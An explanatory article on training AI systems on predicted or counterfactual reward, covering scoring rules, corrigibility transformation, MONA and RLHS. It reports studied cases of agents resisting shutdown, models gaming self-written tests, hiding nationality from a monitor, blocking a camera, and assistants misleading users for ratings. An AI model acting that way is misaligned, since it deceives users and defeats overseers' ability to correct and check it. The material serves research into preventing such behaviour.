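# Training AI Systems on Predicted Reward: Eliciting Accurate Predictions of Counterfactual Reward and Using Them as Objectives

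## What a reward prediction is and why one would train on it

A reward prediction is an estimate of how much reward an AI system will receive, or would have received, for doing something. In the usual form of training, the system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers can also train on a prediction of the reward. The prediction can be about what the system actually did, an action it passed over, or the same action under conditions that never occurred.

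### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems using rewards. The system in training, called the *agent*, interacts with an *environment* in steps. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or a piece of one). Often the only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the answer.

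An agent that cared only about the next reward would never plan, so the usual goal is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. Discounting keeps their sum finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner.

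Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, trained agents in a gridworld, a simulated floor of tiles, where reaching a target tile earned a reward of 32 and the discount factor was 0.95. Suppose the target is five steps away and there are no other rewards along the way. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95, so the return is 0.95⁵ × 32, or about 24.8. A detour of four extra steps would reduce it to about 20.2, so the agent has reason to go straight. With a discount factor of zero, only the reward for the present action would count, and the return would be zero whichever way the agent set off. Researchers call such a goal *myopic*.

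The return usually depends on chance as well. The *action-value*, written Q, is the expected return from taking a given action now and following a given policy afterwards. Hudson's gridworld contains tiles that send a shutdown request with 90% probability. If one such tile is on the direct path, and the agent always complies and receives no reward after shutting down, the action-value of setting out along that path is 0.1 × 24.8, or about 2.5.

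Outside toy cases, nobody can work out action-values by hand, so developers train a *critic*, a neural network (or an extra output of the agent's own network) that estimates return. In the common method, after each step the training procedure compares the critic's estimate for the old state with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state, and adjusts the critic slightly to narrow the gap. *Le Critique* (2026) explains that such estimates are meant to avoid running the policy many times from the same state and averaging the results, which takes a lot of compute and is noisy. The part of the agent that chooses actions is called the *actor*.

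### Three numbers for one action

Now suppose the agent in the gridworld can refuse shutdown requests. On one run, it takes the direct path, receives a request, and complies. Three different numbers describe that choice of path.

- The return it received is 0.
- The predicted return of what it did, estimated before the outcome was known, is 2.5.
- The predicted return of the same path on the supposition that the agent would refuse any request is 24.8.

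(The literature often says "reward" for all of these, including where "return" would be stricter.)

The prediction of 24.8 assumes a *hypothetical*, which is an action, policy or condition that a prediction takes as given, whether or not it occurs. This one did not occur, so 24.8 is an estimate of a *counterfactual reward*. The *principal*, the person or organisation that asks for predictions and sets the agent's goal, chooses the hypothetical and could have chosen a different one.

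People often estimate how well an action they didn't take would have turned out. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) give the example of a player who passed and wonders what would have happened after a shot. They argue that an agent learning from its own experience can answer this from how often shots from that position have gone in. The agent must have taken some shots for this to work.

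### Why train on a hypothetical

A trainer can sometimes try only one action. A hospital that gives a patient one drug does not learn how the same patient would have fared on another, so a trainer who wants to compare the two drugs has to rely on a prediction for at least one of them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions using an AI system to predict outcomes for people to give feedback on in settings that allow only one action. There is little need for such predictions in a simulator, where the trainer can reset and try the other action.

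The true outcome may also come late or be expensive to judge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested whether a prediction could replace it in training a language model that writes long solutions to mathematics problems. They first trained a critic in an ordinary run, using about 560,000 attempts that a program had marked right or wrong. Then they froze the critic and kept training the model with the critic's prediction as the only reward. This worked as well as training on real marks. When they cut attempts off at 4,096 tokens, leaving about half of them unfinished, the model trained on the critic's predictions scored higher than the one trained on real marks, and its training used 19% fewer GPU-hours.

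However, the critic rated longer solutions lower even when they were just as correct, and a model rewarded with the raw score stopped reasoning. Li and colleagues had to correct for length and reduce the score to pass or fail. They also still had to collect the 560,000 marks before they could train the critic. And this critic predicted the reward of what the model actually wrote. Delay and cost are good reasons to train on predictions of some kind, but predicting a hypothetical reward is necessary only when the outcome of interest will never arrive.

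The argument specific to hypothetical rewards concerns the agent's motives. An agent trained on the reward it receives benefits from anything that raises that reward, including things its designer would hate. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent adopts the instrumental goal of interfering with the process that produces its reward, meaning that it interferes because doing so serves another goal. The paper also describes design principles that remove this motive.

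Avoiding shutdown is a simple example of an unwanted motive. In Hudson's gridworld, the direct path is worth 2.5 if the agent complies with shutdown requests and 24.8 if it refuses, so training on received reward teaches the agent to refuse. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent can still press a button that disables the requests. When reaching the button adds four steps, this detour is worth 20.2, which is still more than 2.5. The designer could penalise pressing the button, but that works only for buttons the designer has thought of. If the designer instead gives a large reward for complying, the agent's best plan is to go out of its way to trigger requests.

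Training on the hypothetical avoids this problem. If the reward for every path is the return predicted assuming the agent refuses, the direct path scores 24.8 even when the agent complies, and the detour scores 20.2 because going to the button now only wastes four steps. Hudson's corrigibility transformation uses this idea to turn a goal into one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes its principal requests.

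With training on predicted reward, the designer can worry less about what received reward encourages, but has to worry about whether the predicted reward of 24.8 is accurate.

### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

Whoever or whatever makes the prediction, the *predictor*, needs a reason to make it accurately. The standard tool is a *proper scoring rule*: a way of grading forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the score as a penalty. Let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty for reporting P when one believes Q. The rule is proper if

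S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and *strictly* proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that honesty is the single best report. They trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that weather forecasters could not game.

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Take a forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely. Reporting p brings a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability 0.7 and p² with probability 0.3. The expected penalty is

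0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The squared term is zero at p = 0.7 and positive everywhere else. The remaining 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, derives the general minimum, which is q(1 − q) for a belief q. No report can remove the 0.21, because it comes from the uncertainty of the weather.

For comparison, the table includes a rule that looks just as reasonable, the plain distance between p and y.

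| Report | Expected Brier penalty | Expected distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Under the distance rule, the forecaster who believes 70% gets the best score on average by reporting 100%. The choice of rule therefore matters a lot, and intuition is unreliable for making it.

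The same reasoning applies to return, even though return is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event. Squared error, the ordinary loss for training a critic, is a scoring rule in this sense because it is smallest, on average, when the forecast equals the expected value. A critic trained on it therefore learns to output expected return.

The guarantee rests on assumptions, and a central one here is that the report does not affect the outcome. This holds for rain forecasts but not for inflation forecasts, as Hudson notes in *Joint Scoring Rules*, because people act on predictions of inflation. A principal who chooses actions based on predictions creates the same kind of dependence, so a false report can score better than an honest one.

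The forecaster must also care only about the average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who is paid by a quadratic rule and thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. Reporting 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which averages 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst will report 50% to get the certain payment. This is probably a bigger worry with human forecasters than with critics, since critics are trained to minimise average squared error, which doesn't reward them for making their scores less variable.

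### What ordinary training already does

Training already uses predicted return in established methods. The simplest methods wait for an episode to finish and then make each action more or less likely according to the return that followed. That return is a noisy measure of the action, because bad luck can follow a good action. Actor-critic methods use the critic to reduce the noise. Suppose the critic values the current state at 20, and the agent takes an unrewarded step to a state worth 26.1. Discounted by one step, the new state is worth 24.8. The step was 4.8 better than expected, so training makes it more likely, without waiting for the agent to reach the target.

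It is still unclear whether a critic is worth training for language models. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains one, while group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two across more than 1,200 training runs, most of them on simulated control tasks and 96 on language models. PPO generally did better when each update used a small batch of attempts, and GRPO tended to catch up as batches grew. On short mathematics problems, GRPO matched or beat PPO once batches reached 256 to 1,024 attempts, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. On long tasks at a computer terminal, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048 attempts, the largest batch tested.

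Both methods estimate the change to the policy that would most increase received reward, and this matters more here than which method performs better. The critic helps find that change with less data, and any error in the critic is simply a defect. A counterfactual prediction can play the same role. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) predict what other actions would have returned under the same luck, and subtract that from the actual return so that the agent gets neither credit nor blame for chance. They prove that, under certain conditions, the subtraction leaves the aim of training unchanged.

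Some older methods go further and adjust the actor directly towards the actions the critic rates highest, so using a prediction as a target is not new in itself. In those methods, however, the critic estimates the return the agent will actually get, and it keeps learning from received reward as the agent acts.

Training on the predicted reward for a chosen hypothetical changes which policy the agent learns. An ordinary actor-critic agent with a perfect critic is trained toward the policy that earns the most reward. If the gridworld agent's objective is instead a perfect prediction of what it would earn if it refused shutdown, it gains nothing under that objective by refusing, even though refusing would raise its real expected return from 2.5 to 24.8. The designer intends this difference between the objective and the real return, but it also means that the prediction cannot simply be checked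 against received reward, because an agent that always complies produces no runs in which it refused.

The principal first states the hypothetical, decides who or what will predict, and finds evidence about branches the agent seldom takes. The principal then needs to score the predictions so that the predictor does best by being honest, even when the predictions guide the choice of action. It makes sense to turn the predictions into a reward only after these steps, and the principal still has to keep that reward reliable while an agent optimises it.

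## Stating which hypothetical the prediction is about

"The reward if the agent did X" looks like a complete question, but two predictors who know everything about the environment can answer it differently and both be right. To get a single answer, the principal has to fix four things:

1. the action the agent takes now
2. the policy it follows afterwards
3. the reward function (the rule that turns outcomes into reward) and whose preferences it expresses
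4. which facts about the situation stay as they were

The gridworld prediction was 24.8 with all four fixed. Changing only the later policy, from refusing shutdown requests to complying with them, lowered the prediction to 2.5.

### The policy followed afterwards

Suppose an agent faces two doors. Door A gives a reward of 5 immediately and ends the episode. Door B gives no reward itself but leads to a room with two levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 and the other nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, door B's action-value depends on how the agent will choose between the levers.

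| Later policy | Value of door A | Value of door B |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls the good lever | 5 | 0.9 × 10 = **9** |
| Pulls a lever at random | **5** | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

A critic that learns from the agent early in training, while the agent still guesses, will favour door A. That prediction is correct for a clumsy agent and causes trouble only if someone uses it to train a competent one.

The later policy can also differ from what the agent intends because somebody intervenes. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this case. Suppose a supervisor in the lever room makes the agent pull the worthless lever nine times out of ten. An agent that would pick the good lever can value door B at 9, assuming its own choices go through, or at 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, which is what it will get on average. Q-learning, a standard algorithm whose update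 assumes that the best-rated action comes next, would settle on 9. The related algorithm Sarsa normally updates on the next action that actually occurs, which gives 0.9. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a corrective reward that makes Sarsa learn as if the original policy had continued.

So developers choose a hypothetical when they choose an algorithm, even if they don't realize it. Neither choice is better in every respect. The Q-learning agent has no incentive to get around the supervisor, but it goes through door B and gets an average reward of 0.9 when door A would have given it 5. Langlois and Everitt add that such an agent also won't avoid damaging itself, since damage is just another thing that changes its actions.

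Everitt and colleagues show that this assumption alone can change what an agent does. In their example, two agents judge their plans by the current reward function, which rewards gathering rocks, but a user may change it to reward diamonds. The first agent plans on the assumption that its future self will follow whatever reward function is then in place, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The second plans as though it will go on pursuing rocks regardless, so it sees no reason to avoid the user. The user changes its reward function, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

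### Whose reward function counts

People's preferences change, and an AI system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories that turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate each such recommendation at −100 before the change and +100 after it. Three recommendations in a row are worth −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final ones. If he rates each one as it arrives, he gives the first −100 and the other two +100, for a total of +100.

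In this example, the predicted reward ranges from strongly negative to strongly positive depending on which version of Bob does the rating, even though everyone agrees about what will happen to him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. Using Bob's ratings at each moment gives the system an incentive to change him. Using his initial preferences can lock in whatever he happened to believe at the start. Accepting only policies that every possible Bob likes at least as much as inaction may rule out everything except inaction. They find that all eight either invite undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the same numbers can describe a different situation, in which most people would welcome the influence. The principal therefore has to make a value judgement, and improving the predictor's accuracy doesn't remove that need.

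### Seeing an action and making it happen

Predictors often learn from records of what happened when agents took an action. The average reward in those records can differ from the reward that would follow if someone made an agent take it.

Schulte and Poupart work through a hockey example. The player and the opposing goalie are each healthy half the time, independently of each other. Near the goal, the player shoots only when healthy, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalie is not. A coach who cannot tell who is healthy records 100 occasions near the goal. The player shoots on 50 of them and scores on 25, so the coach sees shots succeed half the time. If the coach then orders a shot on every occasion, there will be 100 shots but still only 25 goals, a success rate of a quarter.

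The player's health is a hidden common cause (a *confounder*) of the shot and the goal. The coach can infer that the player is healthy from seeing a shot, but not from ordering one.

The player does not have this problem. Among the occasions when the player knows they are healthy, shots score half the time, and a deliberate decision to shoot on such an occasion also scores half the time. Writing do(A) for making action A happen, Schulte and Poupart prove that

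P(Y | X, do(A)) = P(Y | X, A)

whenever the known facts X include every direct cause of the action. They argue that an agent learning from its own experience meets this condition because it observes whatever its own decisions respond to. The condition also holds when everybody can see everything, as in the board game Go. It can fail when an agent learns from others. Their example is a self-driving system that learns from drone footage of human drivers, where the footage does not show the tail lights the drivers were reacting to.

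A critic that sees less than the actor is in the coach's position, even if both are part of the same system. An agent that meets the condition still needs to have tried the action.

The hockey example also shows why the principal must specify which facts stay fixed. In the model, a pass near the goal keeps possession half the time, so a healthy player who passes and then shoots has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of scoring. Suppose the player shoots instead and fails to score, which reveals that the goalie is healthy. The chance that the player would have scored by passing first is still 1/4 if the question is about a similar occasion with the goalie's health unknown, but 0 if it is about this same occasion, with the same healthy goalie.

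Schulte and Poupart call these *what-if* and *hindsight* questions. Frequencies from the agent's own experience are enough to answer what-if questions, but answering hindsight questions requires a causal model of how the outcome came about. What-if questions are normally the relevant ones for training a policy to use on new occasions. Hindsight questions are useful for removing luck from the judgement of a single decision, as in *Look Back*.

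### When a correct prediction exists

Even a fully specified question may have no correct answer if the prediction influences the outcome. Researchers call such a prediction *performative*. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, count a forecast F of an outcome Y as correct if it matches the outcomes that follow from making it:

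F = P(Y | do(F)).

A simplified epidemic example illustrates the difficulty. Let F be the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases. Policymakers impose social distancing if F is above 1/2, and otherwise they don't. Distancing always keeps cases low, and without it cases are always high. No value of F is correct, because the true probability is 0 if F is above 1/2 and 1 if it isn't.

Now suppose the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each policy response, 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Policymakers compare them and choose distancing, and cases stay low. Both forecasts are correct, and they would still have been correct if the policymakers had chosen differently.

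This works because, once the response A is known, the forecast makes no further difference:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A).

Boeken and colleagues call this *forecast-invariance*. Their Theorem 1 starts from a causal graph, which is a diagram of which variables can influence which, and assumes nothing else. It proves that four statements are equivalent:

- Every situation that fits the graph has a correct forecast of Y given A.
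- Every such situation has a forecast that is correct at least for the responses that can occur.
- Y given A is forecast-invariant in every such situation.
- A separates F from Y in the graph.

Separation holds, for example, when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response and no hidden factor affects both the response and the outcome. The second condition can fail if officials see hospital data that the forecaster lacks. If they impose distancing despite a mild forecast, the data were probably alarming. The chance of many cases given distancing then depends on the forecast, so invariance fails.

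The theorem is about when accuracy is guaranteed, so a particular forecast can still be correct without separation. If a forecast that a bank will fail causes a run on the bank, that forecast is correct, but a forecast that the bank will survive might also have been correct if it had been made instead. A principal is unlikely to want to train on whichever of the two the predictor happened to pick.

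The principal usually responds to a reward prediction by choosing an action. If the principal acts on the answer, "How much reward will we get?" may have no correct answer, but "How much reward would we get from each action?" does have one under the conditions above.

A problem remains for actions the principal does not choose. Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for every response that has some chance of occurring after the forecast, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the responses that have no chance of occurring. In the epidemic, officials always choose distancing, so if a forecaster put the risk without distancing at 60% instead of 100%, their decision would not change and nobody would discover the error. Observational correctness is therefore not enough for a principal who wants to train on the reward of an untaken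 action. Even when a correct forecast exists, the predictor needs a reason to report it, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally do not provide one.

### Descriptions that are too coarse

Conditioning on an action removes the prediction's influence only if the description of the action covers everything the prediction could affect. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a professor choosing where to have lunch. The professor asks for a prediction about each restaurant but doesn't specify what they would order. If the prediction for one restaurant is that they won't enjoy the meal, they may go there anyway and order something cheap, which they then don't enjoy. A more favorable prediction might also have come true, by leading them to order a better dish. In Boeken's terms, the choice of restaurant does not separate the forecast from the outcome.

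The remedy is to describe actions more finely, with a prediction for each dish at each restaurant. This quickly increases the number of actions, but Hudson proves that a principal can find the best one by repeatedly halving the set. Ten restaurants with twenty dishes each would then take eight comparisons instead of 199. The proof assumes that the principal scores several predictors against one another.

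AI developers have an advantage over the professor because they can often condition on the exact text or command that the agent produces. The agent's later policy is harder to specify. The description "the agent refuses to be changed" leaves open nearly everything else the agent might do, and a prediction can influence anything left open.

### Feedback under a default policy

A hypothetical can also specify which reward function is used to score the agent. The agent can be scored by the reward function it would have learned from people's feedback if it had followed some fixed *default policy*, rather than by the one it learns from the feedback it actually gets. Everitt's doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), and Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018) develop versions of this idea.

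Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain it with an envelope. Tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function will be in the envelope in an hour, and it can write its own. Tell it to maximise the one that would have been there if nobody had switched it on, and writing its own achieves nothing. (The counterfactual oracle, an AI system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, is a relative of this idea.)

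In general, let μ be an environment, h a complete history of actions and observations, and R a reward function. The proposal replaces the reward function the agent would learn from its own history with

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h).

For each environment, one works out which histories the default policy would produce and which reward function the agent would learn from each history, then averages the results. The formula does not include the agent's own policy. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*, and they call a process *riggable* if the agent's choices can shift the reward function it learns on average.

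Their experiment uses a small gridworld in which an agent can ask its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor. If the answer is banker, reaching a pile of money earns 10. If it is doctor, reaching a stethoscope earns 1. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father is closer than the mother. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it gives each career's reward half weight. The default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer is the correct one.

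| What the parents would answer | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Default-policy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown, all combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The ordinary agent does three things that the default-policy agent does not. When it knows the parents would disagree and how, it makes a pointless trip to the mother to get the answer it prefers. When it knows both would answer doctor, it avoids asking and takes the money. When it doesn't know what they would answer, it asks the father because he is nearer.

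These results are less impressive than they look, because the choice of default determined which answer counted as correct. If the researchers had made visiting the father the default, his answer would have been the correct one. The ordinary agent in the bottom row would then have earned its full 5.2, and the default-policy agent in the top row would have pursued the stethoscope. The method stops the agent from influencing the feedback but doesn't improve the feedback itself.

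Everitt and Hutter note that the agent cannot ask for the particular information it needs. It gets that information only if the default policy would have reached situations that produce it, so a poor default can leave the agent without it. They suggest a default policy that seeks out knowledge, or a random one. Simulating the feedback also requires more computation.

An obvious default is the hypothetical in which the system does nothing, and one of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare is close to it. That objective scores the system by the preferences people would have had if the system had stayed inactive. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. He would keep the ambition if the assistant left him alone, so this objective would reward the assistant for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, unhappy. It also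 leaves out any improvement in people's preferences that the system could have helped with.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent may ignore a real change to its reward function if the user would not have made that change under the default policy. This is the most serious drawback for a principal who wants to be able to correct the agent. For example, a user might plausibly object only after seeing the agent break something. Under a harmless default the agent would have broken nothing and the user would not have objected, so the agent could ignore the objection. Hudson's corrigibility transformation instead applies its hypothetical to the later policy, by supposing that the agent refuses the changes its principal requests.

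## Choosing who makes the prediction

Once the principal has chosen the hypothetical, someone or something must predict the reward under it. The main candidates are an overseer (a person or AI system that judges the agent's actions), an evaluator who sees simulated outcomes before judging, and the agent's own critic. Training pushes the agent towards whatever raises the prediction, so it matters how the agent can influence each predictor, as well as what the predictor knows and costs.

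| Predictor | What it knows | Main cost | How the agent can raise the prediction unfairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer who forecasts | What the overseer understands about an action and its likely effects | A careful judgement of each action | Make a bad action look promising |
| Evaluator shown simulated outcomes | Whatever the simulator gets right about the consequences | A simulator, as well as the judging | Steer towards outcomes that the simulator or evaluator gets wrong |
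| The agent's own critic | What the agent's network has learned from experience | Little beyond ordinary training | Find ways to earn reward the designer did not intend |

### Forecasts from an overseer

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer does not want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address hacks that take several steps, where no single step would have earned the reward alone. An overseer may not recognise such a plan as bad, so penalising it is not an option. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), instead removes the agent's reason to set the plan up:

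1. The agent takes an action a in state s.
2. The environment pays any immediate reward, rᴵ(s, a).
3. The overseer estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task, without seeing how it turned out. This estimate is the approval reward, rᴬ(s, a).
4. The training procedure makes the action more or less likely according to rᴵ + rᴬ alone. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it.

The agent's goal is therefore myopic, and its foresight has to come from the overseer.

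One of their test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small gridworld where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes in. Suppose the intended route takes 5 steps and this hack takes 20. The intended route gets 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the hack gets 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the hack.

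Now suppose the overseer's approval for each action equals the reward still to come if the agent goes on to do the task properly. A step towards the hole gives a reward of −0.01 and leaves four steps to go, for a total of −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. A step towards blocking the camera gives the same reward but leaves six steps to go, for a total of −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. The agent therefore heads for the hole, even if it is able to get the second box in.

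Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control its immediate reward and its approval, but no incentive to control any later state or reward. The incentive to control approval is still a problem, because the agent gains if it persuades the overseer that a bad action is good. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within a single step, such as flattering a user, so the designer has to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

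### What happened in the tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods got the same rewards, but only ordinary training let later rewards influence earlier actions.

In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had learned to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list, and although it earned less reward during training, it did better on reliable tests that the researchers had held back.

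In the second, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4. The model trained the ordinary way scored higher because it learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, which got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

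The researchers think the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to do so. In one run, they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it.

In Camera Dropbox, the agent trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour, while the agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera. When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent stopped blocking it. So MONA can remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as keep the agent from discovering it. All three environments are simple, and the two that use language models have only two steps each. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but weaker evidence about long tasks where nobody knows the hack in advance.

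### When the overseer foresees less than the agent

A MONA agent learns only plans whose steps look good to the overseer, which rules out some excellent plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, and an overseer who agreed would have trained the agent not to play it. Because of this limitation, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, in which people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking.

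The agent can still do better than its overseer. If the approval for an action is the reward an expert would collect after it, then rᴵ + rᴬ is the action-value of taking the action and letting the expert continue. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises this value at every step collects at least as much reward as the expert would. If the approval instead assumes the best possible continuation, the agent's policy is optimal. Both results concern the reward given by the environment, so they don't guarantee that the agent behaves as the designer wanted.

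Real forecasts will be worse than this. When the researchers added random noise to the approvals in Camera Dropbox, the agent had to plan several steps ahead to finish the task, and longer planning made it more likely to block the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without blocking the camera at some planning horizon, but a designer who cannot recognise the hack would have trouble finding that horizon.

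*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approvals with learned ones. Two simple classifiers estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The first two rows below come from data that the MONA researchers released, and the third is Heath's best run with learned approval.

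| Training | Intended behaviour | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA, learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

The last 0% is not very reassuring because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most configurations only once. With longer training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to hack it.

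An overseer could also get help with forecasting, for example from a prediction market or a research team. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can bring reward hacking back. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without learning why the forecast was high. When the reward is flawed, a more accurate predictor can therefore be a worse choice for training.

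They usually prefer that the overseer personally estimate how useful an action is, assuming the agent continues the task. Under a stricter rule, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task. This is safer, but it limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out, even though people can often judge plans they could not have produced.

### Showing the evaluator what happens next

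Forecasting is hard, and the agent can make it harder by misleading the person making the forecast. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually rate a response as soon as they read it. If a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may give it a high rating and discover the truth only after buying the television.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose letting the evaluator see the consequences of an interaction before rating it. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a real or simulated user talks to the assistant and makes a decision. A *world model*, which predicts what happens in the environment, then simulates the result. The evaluator sees this result and rates the assistant, which is then trained on the ratings.

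The difference is in where beliefs about the world come from. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) the benefit the user can expect if the world is in state s. The two ratings are estimates of

foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the states the user believes in

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the states the world model predicts.

A false claim that the television has 8K resolution changes the user's beliefs and so raises the foresight value. It does not change the world model's prediction, provided that the world model never sees the conversation. The claim can still affect what the user buys, but the simulated television the user then gets will not have 8K resolution.

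Their main theorem concerns how far ahead the evaluator needs to look. Suppose the evaluator compares two courses of events after seeing N steps of consequences. The value difference behind the comparison is then off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

compared with seeing everything that follows. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A long enough view therefore makes the comparison nearly as good as perfect hindsight. But the theorem treats the consequences on display as real, so it puts no limit on the harm from an inaccurate simulator.

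Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on assistants that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the user had three options and had to ask the assistant about their features. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that failed the user's requirement scored −1. A suitable choice scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 option would have done scored 0.8. A large language model played both the user and the evaluator. The table gives the shopping results for one small assistant trained with PPO.

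| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True benefit to user |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Outcomes simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, users were very satisfied but would have been much better off buying nothing. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered the true benefit, while RLHS raised the benefit.

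A study tested the shopping assistants on 200 people. Right after the conversation, participants rated the two assistants about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the RLHS one. Once they learned whether their purchases met their requirements, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the RLHS assistant's was 3.71. The first assistant had a regret rate of 64% and an average true benefit of −0.16, compared with 23% and 0.43 for the RLHS assistant. Participants chose from a short menu of questions and read prewritten answers, so the study is a limited test of open conversation. It is still good evidence that people's immediate ratings can fail to distinguish a helpful assistant from a misleading one.

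### Simulating outcomes with the agent's own model

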